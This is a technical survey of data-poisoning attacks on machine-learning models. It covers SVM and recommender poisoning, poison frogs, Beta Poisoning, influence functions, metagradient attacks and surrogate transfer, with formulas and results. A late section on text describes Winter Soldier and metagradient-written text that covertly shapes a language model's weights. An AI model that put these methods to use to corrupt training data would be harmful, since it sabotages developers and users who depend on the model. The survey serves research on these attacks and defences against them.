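The bound describes the worst case, in which the difference between the two feature vectors points exactly along w. A random direction among 2,048 features would have only about 1/45 of its length along w, which would reduce the difference in score from 1.5 to about 0.03. The actual difference is probably not random, because the search starts at the base image and stops short of the target, so the remaining difference points partly back towards the base class. Even so, the attack can work at distances well beyond the guaranteed range. With more than two classes, the same argument applies to the poison's lead over each other class, with ‖w‖ replaced by the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors.

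The argument requires matching features, and matching the network's existing class scores would not be enough. Two images with the same scores could still differ in many of the 2,048 features, and a newly trained last layer could use those differences to separate them. Xu and colleagues, however, write the poison frogs objective with a symbol they define as the last layer's outputs, which are the class scores.

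### When the features change too

Retraining every layer breaks the argument because the attacker measured the distance with the old f, and the finished network uses a new one. Suppose retraining increases the distance from 3 to 8 and leaves the poison's margin and ‖w‖ unchanged. The target's score could then be anywhere from −2 to 6.

Training also tends to increase the distance, because moving the poison frog's features away from the airplanes lowers the training loss. Shafahi and colleagues say that making the poison and training the network have opposing aims in this setting. In the general form, the state now includes the parameters of every layer, not just the last.

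The watermark gives the attacker some similarity that does not depend on the old features. With γ = 0.3, it changes the difference between a base image b and the target to

```
γ t + (1 − γ) b − t  =  (1 − γ) (b − t)  =  0.7 (b − t)
```

This brings the base image exactly 30% closer to the target in pixels. If the new features were a linear function of the pixels, the image would also be 30% closer in those features, whatever they were. A neural network's features are not linear, so this is only a rough explanation of why the overlay helps. The target may still keep its label if the remaining distance exceeds what the margin allows.

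### The attacks side by side

| | Support vector machine | Recommender | Poison frogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Maximise hinge loss | Maximise the hit ratio, by minimising a ranking loss plus a penalty on the weights | Minimise feature distance to the target plus pixel distance to the base |
| Data used for scoring | Clean labelled samples, held out from training | Recommendation lists of normal users who have not rated the item | The target image |
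| Inner problem | Training the SVM | Solving the random-walk equation | None in the calculation |
| Source of the gradient | Implicit differentiation of the optimality conditions | Implicit differentiation of the random-walk equation | Ordinary differentiation through a fixed network |
| Variables | Features of the poison point | A fake user's weight on every item | Pixels of the poison image |
| Constraints | Limits on feature values | Weights from 0 to 5, then a limited number of filler items | A penalty or limit on changes to the base image |
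| Label control | The attacker sets a wrong label | No class labels; the attacker sets ratings | None; the image gets an honest label |
| Budget tested | One point, or up to 8% of the training data | Fake users equal to 0.5–5% of normal users | One image with frozen layers, up to 70 with all layers retrained |
| Measure of success | Error on test data | HR@N | The target gets the base class's label |

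The SVM attack literally maximises validation loss. The recommender attack fits that description only if we change the sign and let "loss" mean a proxy for the hit ratio.

For poison frogs, "maximises validation loss" can describe the goal but not the calculation. In their survey, Cinà and colleagues write a targeted attack as a two-level problem that minimises the loss on both ordinary validation samples and target samples with the labels the attacker wants. Dropping the ordinary samples and keeping a single target gives objective A of the dog-and-fish attack. With only two classes, lowering the target's loss for "fish" is the same as raising its loss for "dog", so the attacker is in effect maximising the loss on a validation set of one image. With ten classes the two goals differ, because a higher loss for the true label could lead to any of nine wrong answers. In both cases, the feature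 collision is only a heuristic for changing this loss.

All three attackers optimise a smooth quantity in place of the result they want. The link between the two is weakest in the SVM attack, the one that literally maximises validation loss. Every misclassified sample has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the total is never below the number of errors, but an attacker who raises the total may only be making existing errors worse. The recommender's ranking loss gives a firmer guarantee. If the target is missing from a user's final top-ten list, all ten items score at least as high as the target and each adds at least 0.5 to the loss, so a loss below 5 means that the target is on the list. In the image classifier attack, a small enough feature distance also guarantees success, provided the features stay frozen and training fits the poison. The SVM attack's weaker link may not matter much in practice,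 since hinge loss and classification error had similar surfaces in the two-dimensional test by Biggio and colleagues.

Surveys disagree about how to classify the attacks. Cinà and colleagues list the SVM attack as indiscriminate and bilevel, and poison frogs as a targeted heuristic that avoids the bilevel problem. Their table of attacks covers only computer vision, so it omits the recommender attack. Qiu (2022), in *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning*, also observes that the poison frogs objective is not bilevel, but labels the SVM attack "clean-label" and poison frogs "watermark". Calling the SVM attack clean-label conflicts with the usual definition, because the attack starts by mislabelling a point. "Watermark" fits only the version of poison frogs for retraining every layer, since the dog-and-fish attack used no overlay.

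Xu and colleagues pair the SVM attack with poison frogs, which suits their survey because it is organised by type of data and covers attacks on graphs separately. The SVM attack's method is closer to that of the recommender attack, because both attackers differentiate the system's response to the poison.

### Whether the SVM attack needs two levels

The simplest alternative to the SVM attack is to flip labels and leave the features unchanged. Flipping labels at random requires no calculation, but choosing the best ones is another two-level problem. There are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 20 labels out of 100, and each choice would require a new training run. Qiu describes a method by Paudice and colleagues that needs less computation. It repeatedly flips whichever label most increases the loss on a validation set.

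In *The Hammer and the Nut*, Cinà and colleagues ask whether an attacker needs the two-level problem at all when the victim is a linear classifier. They point out that random flips can waste part of the budget on points in sparse regions, where a wrong label has little effect. Their method, Beta Poisoning, places wrongly labelled points where the attacked class is densest:

```
maximise over x_p:    average over x of  exp(−‖x_p − x‖² / h)

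subject to:    x_lb ≤ x_p ≤ x_ub
```

The average is over the attacker's own samples x of the attacked class, and h is the average distance between pairs of these samples. The attacker then gives the poison the label of another class. The objective contains no model and no training data, so the attacker has nothing to retrain.

The attacker also reduces the number of variables by building each poison as a weighted sum of real samples, called prototypes:

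1. Pick k samples of the attacked class at random.
2. Give each one a random weight β between 0 and 1.
3. Add up the weighted samples and clip the result to the permitted range.
4. Adjust the weights by gradient ascent to increase the density.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the density changes by less than 0.00001.

Fifteen prototypes were enough for MNIST and 30 for CIFAR-10, so the attacker optimises 15 numbers instead of 784, or 30 instead of 3,072.

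Gulciftci and Gursoy found that the resulting poisons lie close together, near the mean of the attacked class. This position is effective against a linear classifier because the classifier's score at the mean of several points equals the average of their scores. Suppose training fits a wrongly labelled point at the exact mean of the attacker's validation samples, giving it a score of 1 on the wrong side. The samples' average score is then the same, so their average hinge loss is at least 2. Fitting the poison therefore forces up the validation loss, much as fitting a poison frog forces the target to change its label. In effect, Beta Poisoning makes the poison collide with the average of a class, using pixels instead of learned features.

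The trained classifier may not fit these poisoned samples, however, because the correctly labelled samples around them pull it the other way. The attacker therefore needs many poisoned samples. Cinà and colleagues tested the attack with up to 20% of the training data poisoned.

They attacked linear SVMs and logistic regression on two pairs of MNIST digits (4 against 0, and 9 against 8) and two pairs of CIFAR-10 classes (frog against ship, and horse against ship). They compared Beta Poisoning with random label flips and with two-level attacks (the 2012 method for the SVM and a later adaptation for logistic regression). On MNIST, Beta Poisoning reduced test accuracy about as much as the two-level attacks, and more when the classifier had weaker regularisation. They report consistent results on CIFAR-10. The paper presents these accuracies only as curves averaged over five runs, but it gives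 exact running times. The table shows the seconds needed to make 100 poisons for MNIST or 75 for CIFAR-10, with ranges across the two pairs of classes; a larger C means weaker regularisation.

| Classifier and data | Two-level attack, C = 1 | Two-level attack, C = 100 | Beta Poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, MNIST | 123–132 | 149–168 | 11 |
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 261–285 | 458–460 | 11 |
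| SVM, CIFAR-10 | 79–116 | 40–47 | 6–7 |
| Logistic regression, CIFAR-10 | 16,851–17,788 | 6,386–7,030 | 7–9 |

Beta Poisoning was between 6 and about 2,600 times faster. The largest gap, nearly five hours against seven seconds, probably comes from inverting the matrix dG/ds, which for logistic regression has a row for every weight. Cinà and colleagues note that the inversion takes time proportional to the cube of the number of parameters. Going from 784 pixels to 3,072 should multiply that time by about 60. The measured time per poison rose by a factor of 86 for the first pair of classes at C = 1, and by 19 at C = 100. For an SVM, the matrix has a row for each margin support vector plus one for the bias, so its size does not grow directly with the number of pixels.

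A heuristic cannot produce a higher validation loss than the true solution of the two-level problem, which maximises that loss. If Beta Poisoning did more damage, the likely reason is that the gradient search stopped at a poor local maximum, although some of the difference could come from measuring the damage on separate test data. Cinà and colleagues' two-dimensional example supports this reading. For a single poison point, the two-level objective is highest in a far corner of the permitted range, but Beta Poisoning puts the point in the middle of the class. The two-level problem therefore still correctly describes what the SVM attacker wants, but with a linear classifier and a large budget, the attacker can often do as much damage without solving it.

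Cinà and colleagues also attacked linear SVMs with three classes of digits, which the 2012 algorithm cannot handle, but they left non-linear classifiers to future work. Gulciftci and Gursoy report that Kara and colleagues later tested both linear and non-linear classifiers and showed that the attack is effective on linear ones. The argument about averages fails for a non-linear classifier because its score at the mean of a class is a poor predictor of its scores elsewhere. A curved boundary can enclose the cluster of poisons and leave most of the class on the correct side.

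## Maximising validation loss for neural networks

Beta Poisoning relies on a property of linear classifiers that neural networks lack. An attacker who wants to raise a network's overall error therefore has to tackle the two-level problem and work out how the poison changes the trained model. This can be done for an SVM by solving a small system of linear equations. Researchers have tried several substitutes for neural networks, but until 2025 the resulting attacks did little damage to accurate networks.

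### Why the SVM calculation does not carry over

An SVM's training problem is convex, so any local minimum (a solution that no small change can improve) is the best solution overall. A neural network's training loss has many local minima, and the one that training ends in depends on the random starting weights and the order of the training images, so the poison alone does not determine the trained model.

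Developers also tend to stop training before the network reaches the bottom of a valley. Implicit differentiation assumes that the training gradient is exactly zero, and the average from the first worked example shows what happens when it isn't. Suppose the developer finds the prediction by gradient descent, starting from 0 with a step size of 0.1. After T steps,

```
θ_T  =  (p/10) × (1 − 0.9^T)
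```

Moving the poison p by 1 moves the prediction by 0.065 after 10 training steps and by 0.0998 after 60. Implicit differentiation gives 0.1 in both cases because it assumes training has converged. With one parameter, this error only makes the hypergradient too large. In a network, some combinations of weights converge much faster than others, so the hypergradient may also point in the wrong direction.

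The third obstacle is the size of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which the attacker must invert. It has one row and one column per parameter, so even a small digit classifier with 450,000 parameters has a Hessian of about 200 billion entries, or some 800 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. Inverting such a matrix is impractical. The inverse may not even exist, because a network's loss is often flat in some directions. Where the loss curves downwards, the formula is no longer justified.

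### Influence functions

Koh and Liang keep implicit differentiation but avoid building the Hessian. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, the effect of moving one training sample z = (x, y) on the validation loss is

```
dL_val/dx  ≈  −(1/n) × ∇L_val · H⁻¹ · (∂/∂x of ∇L(z, θ))
```

where n is the number of training samples, H is the Hessian, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters θ. The last factor measures how the sample's own training gradient changes when its pixels change. Koh and Liang note that their attack is mathematically equivalent to the earlier one on SVMs.

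Multiplying from the left again saves work because the attacker solves H v = ∇L_val for only one vector v, using a method that needs only products of H with a vector. Software can compute each product in about the time it takes to compute one gradient, for example by comparing the gradients at two nearby parameter settings. The attacker can also estimate v from randomly drawn training samples. For a digit classifier with 55,000 training images, ten repeats of 5,000 draws gave accurate results.

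For networks, Koh and Liang add a small constant to the diagonal of the Hessian, a step called damping, so that the approximate loss has upward curvature in every direction. They tested this on a network that had not finished training, by removing influential images and training further. The predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86. But the network had only 2,616 parameters, and the test removed images rather than altering their pixels.

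Their dog-and-fish attack usually targeted one test image, but one version came closer to maximising validation loss. It raised the average loss over 30 photographs of the same dog by imperceptibly altering one training image. The retrained classifier got 16 of the 30 wrong. As before, they retrained only the last layer, whose training problem is convex, so this result doesn't show that the method can poison a whole network.

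### Differentiating through the training steps

An attacker can instead differentiate the steps that training actually took. This requires no optimum and no inverse. Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, train a model for T steps of gradient descent and then work backwards from the final weights w_T:

```
start:      dw  =  ∇L_val(w_T),    dx  =  0

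repeat:     dx  ←  dx  −  η dw · (∂/∂x of ∇L_train(w_t))
            dw  ←  dw  −  η dw · H(w_t)
            w_{t−1}  =  w_t  +  η ∇L_train(w_t)
```

η is the training step size, dw tracks how the validation loss depends on the weights at step t, and dx accumulates the hypergradient. The first two updates again need only matrix-vector products. The last one reconstructs the previous weights, so the attacker doesn't have to store them. The running time is proportional to T, and the attacker can keep T small, with 60 steps for logistic regression on ten digits and 200 for a small network.

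The reconstruction is only approximate for plain gradient descent, because the forward step used the gradient at the earlier weights, which the attacker no longer has. In the average example with p = 5, the first step moves the prediction from 0 to 0.05. The gradient at 0.05 is −0.45, so reversing the step with it gives 0.005 instead of 0. Each error is small if the steps are small, but the errors build up over a long training run.

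Muñoz-González and colleagues tested the attack on a spam filter with 100 training emails. An attacker who controlled 15% of the training data raised the error to about 30% for two linear classifiers and about 25% for a network with ten hidden neurons. On a ransomware dataset, the network was about as vulnerable as the linear classifiers.

The attack affected the larger network much less. This was a convolutional network (one that applies the same small filters across an image) with over 450,000 parameters, trained on 1,000 images of three digits. Ten poison images raised its error slightly, but not significantly. The same number raised the error of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3%, while random label flips raised it only to 2.1%. Muñoz-González and colleagues suggested that deep networks seem more resilient, at least in this simple case and with about 1% poison. But a weak attack would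 have produced the same result, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

### Choosing a bad model first

Another approach avoids training a model during the search for poison samples. The attacker first picks a model that behaves badly, then looks for samples that would cause training to produce it.

In the averaging example, an attacker might want a prediction of 0.5. Training stops where the total gradient is zero. At 0.5, the nine clean points contribute 9 × 0.5 to the gradient and the poison contributes 0.5 − p. The sum is zero when p = 5, so the attacker can find the poison value without training a model. A prediction of 1 would require p = 10, which is outside the permitted range of −5 to 5. The attacker can therefore choose a target model that no permitted poison can produce.

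Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, find the poison one point at a time:

1. Train a model on the clean data and the poison found so far.
2. Find the point on which this model's loss exceeds the target model's loss by the most.
3. Add that point to the poison and repeat.

Each new poison point has a higher loss under the current model than under the target model, so retraining moves the model towards the target. The algorithm retrains after each point but never has to differentiate through training. Suya and colleagues prove that the trained model approaches any attainable target. With suitable regularisation, the largest remaining difference in loss after T poison points is at most a constant times log(T)/T. They also derive a lower bound on the number of points needed. Their convergence proof requires a convex loss, which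 rules out neural networks, and they leave open how to choose the most damaging target.

Gradient Cancelling, which Lu, Kamath and Yu published in 2023, applies the idea to neural networks. The attacker starts from the weights of a clean network and corrupts them directly, to get nearby weights θ_p with low accuracy. The attacker then adjusts the poison to bring the total training gradient at θ_p close to zero. This takes far less computation than following a whole training run, because every gradient is at the same θ_p. If the poison makes up a share ε of the training data, its average gradient must satisfy

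```
g_poison(θ_p)  =  −((1 − ε)/ε) × g_clean(θ_p)
```

With ε = 2.5%, the poison's average gradient must be 39 times as large as the clean data's. An attacker can reduce the gradient required by choosing θ_p closer to the clean weights, but such a choice usually does less damage. Even if the gradients cancel exactly, θ_p is only one of many points where training could stop, and training from a new random start may end at another.

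### Aligning gradients for a targeted attack

The same difficulty arises in targeted attacks on whole networks, although their objective concerns only one instance. As before, A is the loss on the target image under the attacker's chosen label, and the attacker wants to make it small.

In *MetaPoison* (2020), Huang, Geiping and colleagues unroll a few training steps, which means writing them out as one long formula and differentiating it:

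```
θ_1  =  θ_0  −  η ∇L_train(θ_0, z)
θ_2  =  θ_1  −  η ∇L_train(θ_1, z)

minimise over the poison z:    A(θ_2)
```

Unrolling two training steps takes little memory, but it gives the poison's effect only on a network with weights θ_0. The victim's network will pass through many other values of the weights, so MetaPoison averages the hypergradient over several networks at different stages of training.

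*Witches' Brew*, by Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), replaces the unrolled steps with a condition on gradients. Let g(z) be the gradient of the poison images' training loss, computed with their honest labels. The attacker alters the pixels, within a small limit, to

```
maximise over z:    cos φ  =  (∇A · g(z)) / (‖∇A‖ ‖g(z)‖)
```

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. If the developer takes a training step of size η on the poison, the attacker's loss becomes

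```
A(θ − η g)  ≈  A(θ)  −  η ∇A · g  =  A(θ)  −  η ‖∇A‖ ‖g‖ cos φ
```

If the poison gradient has a positive cosine with ∇A, a small enough gradient step on the poison's own loss also lowers A. Suppose ∇A is (3, 4) and the step size is 0.1. A poison gradient of (1, 0) has a cosine of 0.6 and lowers A by about 0.3. A gradient of the same length aligned with ∇A, (0.6, 0.8), lowers A by about 0.5, while (0.8, −0.6) has no first-order effect.

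The approximation fails if the step is too long. If the slope of A changes by at most β per unit of distance, A is certain to fall when η‖g‖ is less than 2‖∇A‖ cos φ/β. The clean images also contribute to each real training step, and their contribution may increase A. Their gradients are small near the end of training, so a few aligned poison images have more influence then.

MetaPoison and gradient matching are closely related. If MetaPoison unrolled a single step on the poison, minimising A would mean maximising ∇A · g, the numerator of the cosine. Gradient matching replaces the feature match in poison frogs with a match in the direction of training, so it doesn't depend on frozen layers. But the condition is still local, so the alignment may disappear as the weights change.

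### Replaying a full training run

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, return to the original objective and differentiate through the entire training run. They call the result a metagradient. Let s_t be the state of training at step t, which includes the weights and any running averages that the training algorithm keeps, and let L_val be the validation loss at the end. Then

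```
training:        s_{t+1}  =  h_t(s_t, z)

going back:      a_T  =  dL_val/ds_T
                 a_t  =  a_{t+1} · (∂h_t/∂s_t)

metagradient:    sum over all steps t of   a_{t+1} · (∂h_t/∂z)
```

The function h_t is one training step, and a_t measures how much a small change to the state at step t would alter the final loss. Each term in the sum is the effect of the poison z through one step. The sum is exact for the training run that took place, whether or not it reached an optimum.

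The backward calculation needs every training state in reverse order, but storing them all would take too much memory for a large model. Reconstructing them by reversing the training steps, as the back-gradient method does, fails for ordinary gradient descent. The team's algorithm, REPLAY, instead stores a few states and reruns training from those to recover the others when needed.

For a run of 4,096 steps, REPLAY trains the model once and saves 16 states, spaced 256 steps apart. It then reruns the last 256 steps, saving every 16th state, and reruns the last 16 of those steps, saving every state. It differentiates through these 16 steps, deletes their states and moves on to the previous 16. In general, splitting a run of T steps into k parts at each level requires about k log_k(T) stored states and 1 + log_k(T) times the computation of training once. For the 4,096-step run, k = 16 requires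 48 stored states and four runs' worth of steps, compared with 4,096 states and one run if every state is saved. With k = 2, it requires 24 states and 13 runs.

The rerun must reproduce the original exactly, so the attacker fixes the order of the data and every other random choice. Differentiating each step also takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary backward pass. Engstrom and colleagues used the method on models with up to 2 billion parameters, but to select training data rather than poison it.

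### Making the metagradient useful

Even an exact metagradient can be useless. When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training, it often returned infinite values. Training can amplify a tiny change to an image over thousands of steps, so the validation loss may vary so sharply with the poison that its gradient at one point does not predict the effect of even a small change.

The team therefore looked for training procedures that respond steadily to changes in the data, a property they call metasmoothness. To measure it, they pick a random direction in which to alter the training images and train three models: one on the original images, one on images moved a distance h, and one on images moved 2h. If training is smooth, a weight that increased over the first h should usually increase over the second. The score is

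```
S  =  Σ_i  d_i × sign(first change in weight i) × sign(second change in weight i)  /  Σ_i d_i
```

where d_i is the size of the weight's total change across the three models. S runs from −1 to 1. For example, suppose one weight goes from 0 to 1 to 2 and another goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0.5. The first counts +2 and the second −0.5, which gives a score of 1.5/2.5, or 0.6. The test needs no metagradients, so it can identify a poor training procedure without relying on a calculation that may itself be unstable.

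For ResNet-9, a small image network, several changes raised the score:

- making the layers wider
- normalising the numbers inside the network before each nonlinear step instead of after it
- replacing maximum pooling, which keeps only the largest number in a small patch, with average pooling
- scaling down the final outputs.

The smoothest versions were nearly as accurate as the best ones. Smoothness predicted how far gradient ascent could raise the validation loss, which was the purpose of measuring it.

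### The attack on CIFAR-10

Engstrom and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into 40,000 training images, 10,000 validation images and 10,000 test images. The attacker may replace 1,000 of the training images, or 2.5%, and starts with those images unaltered. Each round has four steps:

1. Train a new network, from new random weights and in a new order, on the data with the current poison.
2. Compute the metagradient of the loss on a random batch of validation images.
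3. Move every value in the poison by a fixed amount, up or down according to the sign of its metagradient.
4. Clip the result so that the poison remains valid.

Steps 3 and 4 are a signed version of the gradient ascent that Biggio and colleagues used on the SVM:

```
z  ←  clip( z  +  η × sign(metagradient) )
```

Using only the sign prevents a few very large entries from outweighing the others. Training a new network each round also helps, because the attacker cannot tune the poison to one set of starting weights.

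The values in z include the pixels and the labels. A poison sample's label is a set of ten probabilities that add up to 1, rather than a single class, and the attacker may change them in every round. Biggio and colleagues had fixed the label in advance, so the new attack gives the attacker more freedom, but it requires the developer to accept labels written by the attacker. This is far from the clean-label setting, and the pixels don't have to stay close to the original picture.

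With 1,000 poison samples, test accuracy fell from 92.4% to 78%, so the error rate almost tripled. In a test set of 10,000, that is about 1,440 more mistakes. By comparison, a single-layer network trained on clean CIFAR-10 data reaches 83% accuracy.

With the same budget, Gradient Cancelling lowered accuracy by less than 1 percentage point, although Lu and colleagues had reported larger drops. Engstrom and colleagues attribute the difference to their requirement that every poison be a valid image, with colour values between 0 and 1. The requirement matters because the poison's gradients have to be 39 times as large as the clean ones. In a network's first layer, the gradient contains the input as a factor, so without a limit on colour values, an attacker can enlarge the gradient by using impossibly bright pixels. A developer could block such poison by checking that each file was a valid image.

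An attacker cannot make the developer use a metasmooth training procedure, so the team also trained an ordinary version of the network on the same poisoned data. Accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%, a loss of 10.2 percentage points, or about 70% of the 14.4-point loss on the smoothed version. The smaller loss is the more realistic figure, although the two networks were still closely related and the attacker knew all the training data.

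### A faster approximate inverse

*Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (Liao, Dangel and Yu, 2026) improves implicit differentiation by replacing the Hessian with an approximation that is easy to invert. The approximation, Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (KFAC), treats each layer of a network separately and approximates the layer's large curvature matrix with two small matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs.

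For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the exact matrix has a million rows and a trillion entries. The two KFAC matrices have 1,000 rows and a million entries each. If V is the layer's share of the validation gradient, arranged as a table with the same shape as the weights, the attacker approximates the inverse Hessian's effect on it by

```
B⁻¹ V A⁻¹
```

where A is the input matrix and B the gradient matrix. KFAC ignores connections between layers, so it gives up accuracy for speed.

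Liao and colleagues put KFAC into total gradient descent ascent (TGDA), a poisoning attack by Lu, Kamath and Yu, with 3% poison. The table shows the loss of accuracy in percentage points. BOME is a two-level method that avoids second derivatives.

| Model and data | Clean accuracy | TGDA | TGDA with KFAC | BOME | Label flips | Hours, TGDA | Hours, with KFAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.34% | 2.78 | 5.40 | 2.22 | 1.52 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
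| Fully connected network, MNIST | 98.02% | 1.48 | 3.99 | 1.63 | 0.05 | 7.3 | 3.2 |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 64.30% | 2.04 | 3.44 | 2.15 | 0.17 | 21.5 | 6.2 |

KFAC made every attack stronger and faster. Its better approximation of the hypergradient let attacks do up to about two and a half times as much damage with the same poisoning budget.

Liao and colleagues take the smaller drops for the two networks as a sign that complex models are less vulnerable, but their figures also support a different reading. On MNIST, the attack tripled the error of the fully connected network, from 2.0% to 6.0%, while the error of logistic regression rose by a factor of 1.7, from 7.7% to 13.1%. The network lost fewer percentage points partly because it made so few errors before the attack.

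In another experiment, the two-level method did worse than a simpler one, as it sometimes had against Beta Poisoning. Liao and colleagues made "unlearnable" images, which are altered slightly to try to stop a network from learning anything useful from them. With KFAC, the two-level attack reduced a ResNet-18 network's accuracy from 92.4% to 42.3% in 3.8 hours. Error minimisation, which does not involve a two-level problem, reduced it to 32.7% in under half an hour.

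### Whether deep networks resist indiscriminate poisoning

The view that deep networks resist indiscriminate poisoning came from a series of failed or weak attacks. Engstrom and colleagues note that researchers had struggled to reduce accuracy by more than one percentage point per 1% of the data poisoned. On the convolutional network of Liao and colleagues, the original TGDA attack reduced accuracy by 0.7 points per 1% of data poisoned, and the KFAC version by 1.1. Metagradient descent reduced it by 5.8 points per 1% on the smoothed network and 4.1 on the ordinary one.

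Much of the earlier resistance was therefore due to weak attacks. The ordinary ResNet-9 had no defences, as before, but lost 10 points of accuracy once the attacker had a usable gradient. Its error was 17% with 2.5% poison, in the same range as that of the 2012 linear SVMs with 4–6%. This is only a loose comparison, because the SVMs had far fewer training images and their attacker could not adjust the labels during the attack.

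Networks do seem to resist careless poisoning. When 3% of the labels were flipped, the convolutional network lost only 0.17 points and the fully connected one 0.05. The damage from metagradient descent is therefore unlikely to come from wrong labels alone, although the headline result does not separate the effect of the labels from that of the pixels. That result also comes from one small network and one dataset, and each round of the attack takes several times the computation of training the network. It shows that such a network can be poisoned badly, but it is little guide to how the damage would change with a model and dataset a thousand times larger.

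### Optimising text

Language models add a new difficulty because an attacker cannot change a word by a small amount, as they can a pixel's brightness. Two recent methods get around this in different ways, and both are designed to cause a specific effect chosen by the attacker instead of a general rise in error.

*Winter Soldier* (2025) uses gradient matching to make a model learn a secret sequence that never appears in its training data. The attacker optimises probabilities over possible tokens so that training on text drawn from them pushes the model in nearly the same direction as training on the secret would. The attacker then samples text from those probabilities and inserts it at random places in the training data.

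Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, use metagradients to train one language model to write training text for another. They give each text a weight in the second model's training loss and compute how a small increase in that weight would affect their objective. They use this effect as the text's reward, and reinforcement learning makes the first model more likely to produce texts with high rewards. The objective can be any quantity with a gradient, including a validation loss.

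In one test, the writer paraphrased Wikipedia articles to train GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, so that 441 of its weights would rise or fall in the pattern of a QR code. After 200 rounds, each with 98,304 paraphrases, training on the writer's text produced a code that a phone could scan. In a smaller version, which used 42 weights to draw the number 67, the paraphrases still looked normal. Thrush and colleagues warn that attackers could use the method for subtle poisoning.

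Only metagradients computed through 96 training steps with Adam, a popular training algorithm, produced a perfect 67. When computed through a single step of plain gradient descent, the metagradient reduced to the inner product of the gradient of the text and the gradient of the objective, which is close to what gradient matching uses. The writer did not learn the task in the tests that relied on this version. In all these experiments, the writer supplied all the text for the extra training. An attacker who supplied 1% of the data would have much less control.

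Longer training may also undo the effect. Infusion (Rosser et al., 2026) uses influence functions to choose and alter existing training samples. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), Infusion changes behaviour reliably only in image models, and its effects on language models shrink as training continues.

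## Attacking a model the attacker cannot inspect

Engstrom and colleagues computed poison for one version of a small network, and it lost about 30% of its effect on a closely related version. Most real attackers would know much less about the victim's model, so they would have to compute poison against a surrogate model and hope that it transfers.

Poison can overfit to a surrogate, much as a model can overfit to its training data, if it relies on a property of the surrogate that the victim's model lacks. In the averaging example, moving the poison point further out keeps increasing the damage to a surrogate that takes the mean, but soon makes no further difference to a victim that takes the median.

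### What predicts transfer between classifiers

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, analyse attacks that maximise validation loss. Suppose the attacker may move a poison sample a small distance ε and moves it along the surrogate's hypergradient. To a first approximation, the result is

```
rise in the victim's validation loss  ≈  ε × ‖g‖ × cos φ
```

where g is the victim's own hypergradient and φ is the angle between it and the surrogate's. A white-box attacker has a cosine of 1. If ε is 0.5 and g has length 2, that attacker raises the loss by 1. A surrogate with a cosine of 0.7 gives a rise of 0.7, and one with a cosine of −0.2 lowers the loss by 0.2.

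The length of g depends only on the victim. Regularisation tends to shorten it, because a heavily penalised model changes less in response to any one training point. In the SVM attack, for example, the hypergradient is proportional to the poison's dual variable, which can grow larger when regularisation is weak. The cosine depends on both the surrogate and the victim. Demontis and colleagues add a third factor, which is how much the surrogate's loss surface varies when the attacker trains the surrogate on different samples of data. If it varies a lot, the attacker may find a maximum that the victim's loss does not have.

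The poisoning experiments tested these ideas on MNIST images of 8s and 9s, with 500 images for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. The results are averages over ten random splits. Poison made up to 20% of the training data. The surrogates were linear SVMs, SVMs with an RBF kernel, logistic regression and ridge classifiers, each in a weakly and a strongly regularised version. The victims also included random forests (which combine many decision trees) and neural networks.

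Weak regularisation made all four types of classifier more vulnerable to a white-box attack, and the difference was statistically significant for each. In a repeat of the experiment on photographs of faces, the difference was significant for three of the four.

Demontis and colleagues found that the best surrogate depended on the type of attack. For evasion, strongly regularised surrogates usually worked best because their loss surfaces are smoother. For poisoning, the best surrogates were generally regularised about as strongly as the victim, which improved the alignment of the gradients. Variability mattered less, and higher variability even helped with SVM surrogates. On the face dataset, the transfer rates of weakly and strongly regularised surrogates did not differ significantly, perhaps because the training sets had only 300 images.

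Alignment correlated with transfer, but an attacker cannot measure alignment without inspecting the victim's model. The practical advice is therefore to find out how strongly the victim regularises its model and use the same strength.

Some poison computed on a surrogate model did more damage to the victim than poison computed directly against the victim. Gradient ascent stops at a local maximum, and a smoother surrogate can lead the search to a better one. White-box results are therefore not a strict upper limit on what a black-box attacker can achieve.

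Random forests resisted the transferred poison well, and so did neural networks when the poison came from strongly regularised linear surrogates. The team suggests that these flexible models can fit a few odd samples without changing their other predictions. The team had no surrogate networks, because there was no efficient way to maximise a network's validation loss at the time, so the experiment provides little evidence about transfer from one network to another.

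### Surrounding the target

Researchers have studied transfer between networks mainly for targeted clean-label attacks. Shafahi and colleagues' poison frogs attack makes a poison image whose features match the target's in one known network. Another network computes different features, so two images that match in the first may differ widely in the second.

Looking for a collision in many surrogate networks at once works badly, for reasons that Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) explain in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*. Each network adds hundreds or thousands of features that every poison has to match. The search often matches them by adding a visible trace of the target to the poison, so that a picture of a hook shows the outline of a fish. Even then, the poison may not match the target in a network that the attacker did not use.

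Zhu and colleagues relax the requirement. They let the poisons stay away from the target as long as some weighted average of their features lies close to it. For a linear last layer, the score of a weighted average is the average of the scores:

```
score( Σ_j c_j f(p_j) )  =  Σ_j c_j score(p_j)

where every c_j ≥ 0 and the c_j add up to 1
```

The possible averages of the poisons' features form a convex polytope, the smallest convex shape that contains those features. If the target's features lie inside it, any linear classifier that gives every poison the intended label must also give the target that label. This is not guaranteed when the target lies outside, because some linear classifier then labels all the poisons as intended but not the target.

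When the target is a distance r from the nearest average, the bound from the poison frogs attack applies again:

```
score(t)  ≥  Σ_j c_j score(p_j)  −  ‖w‖ × r
```

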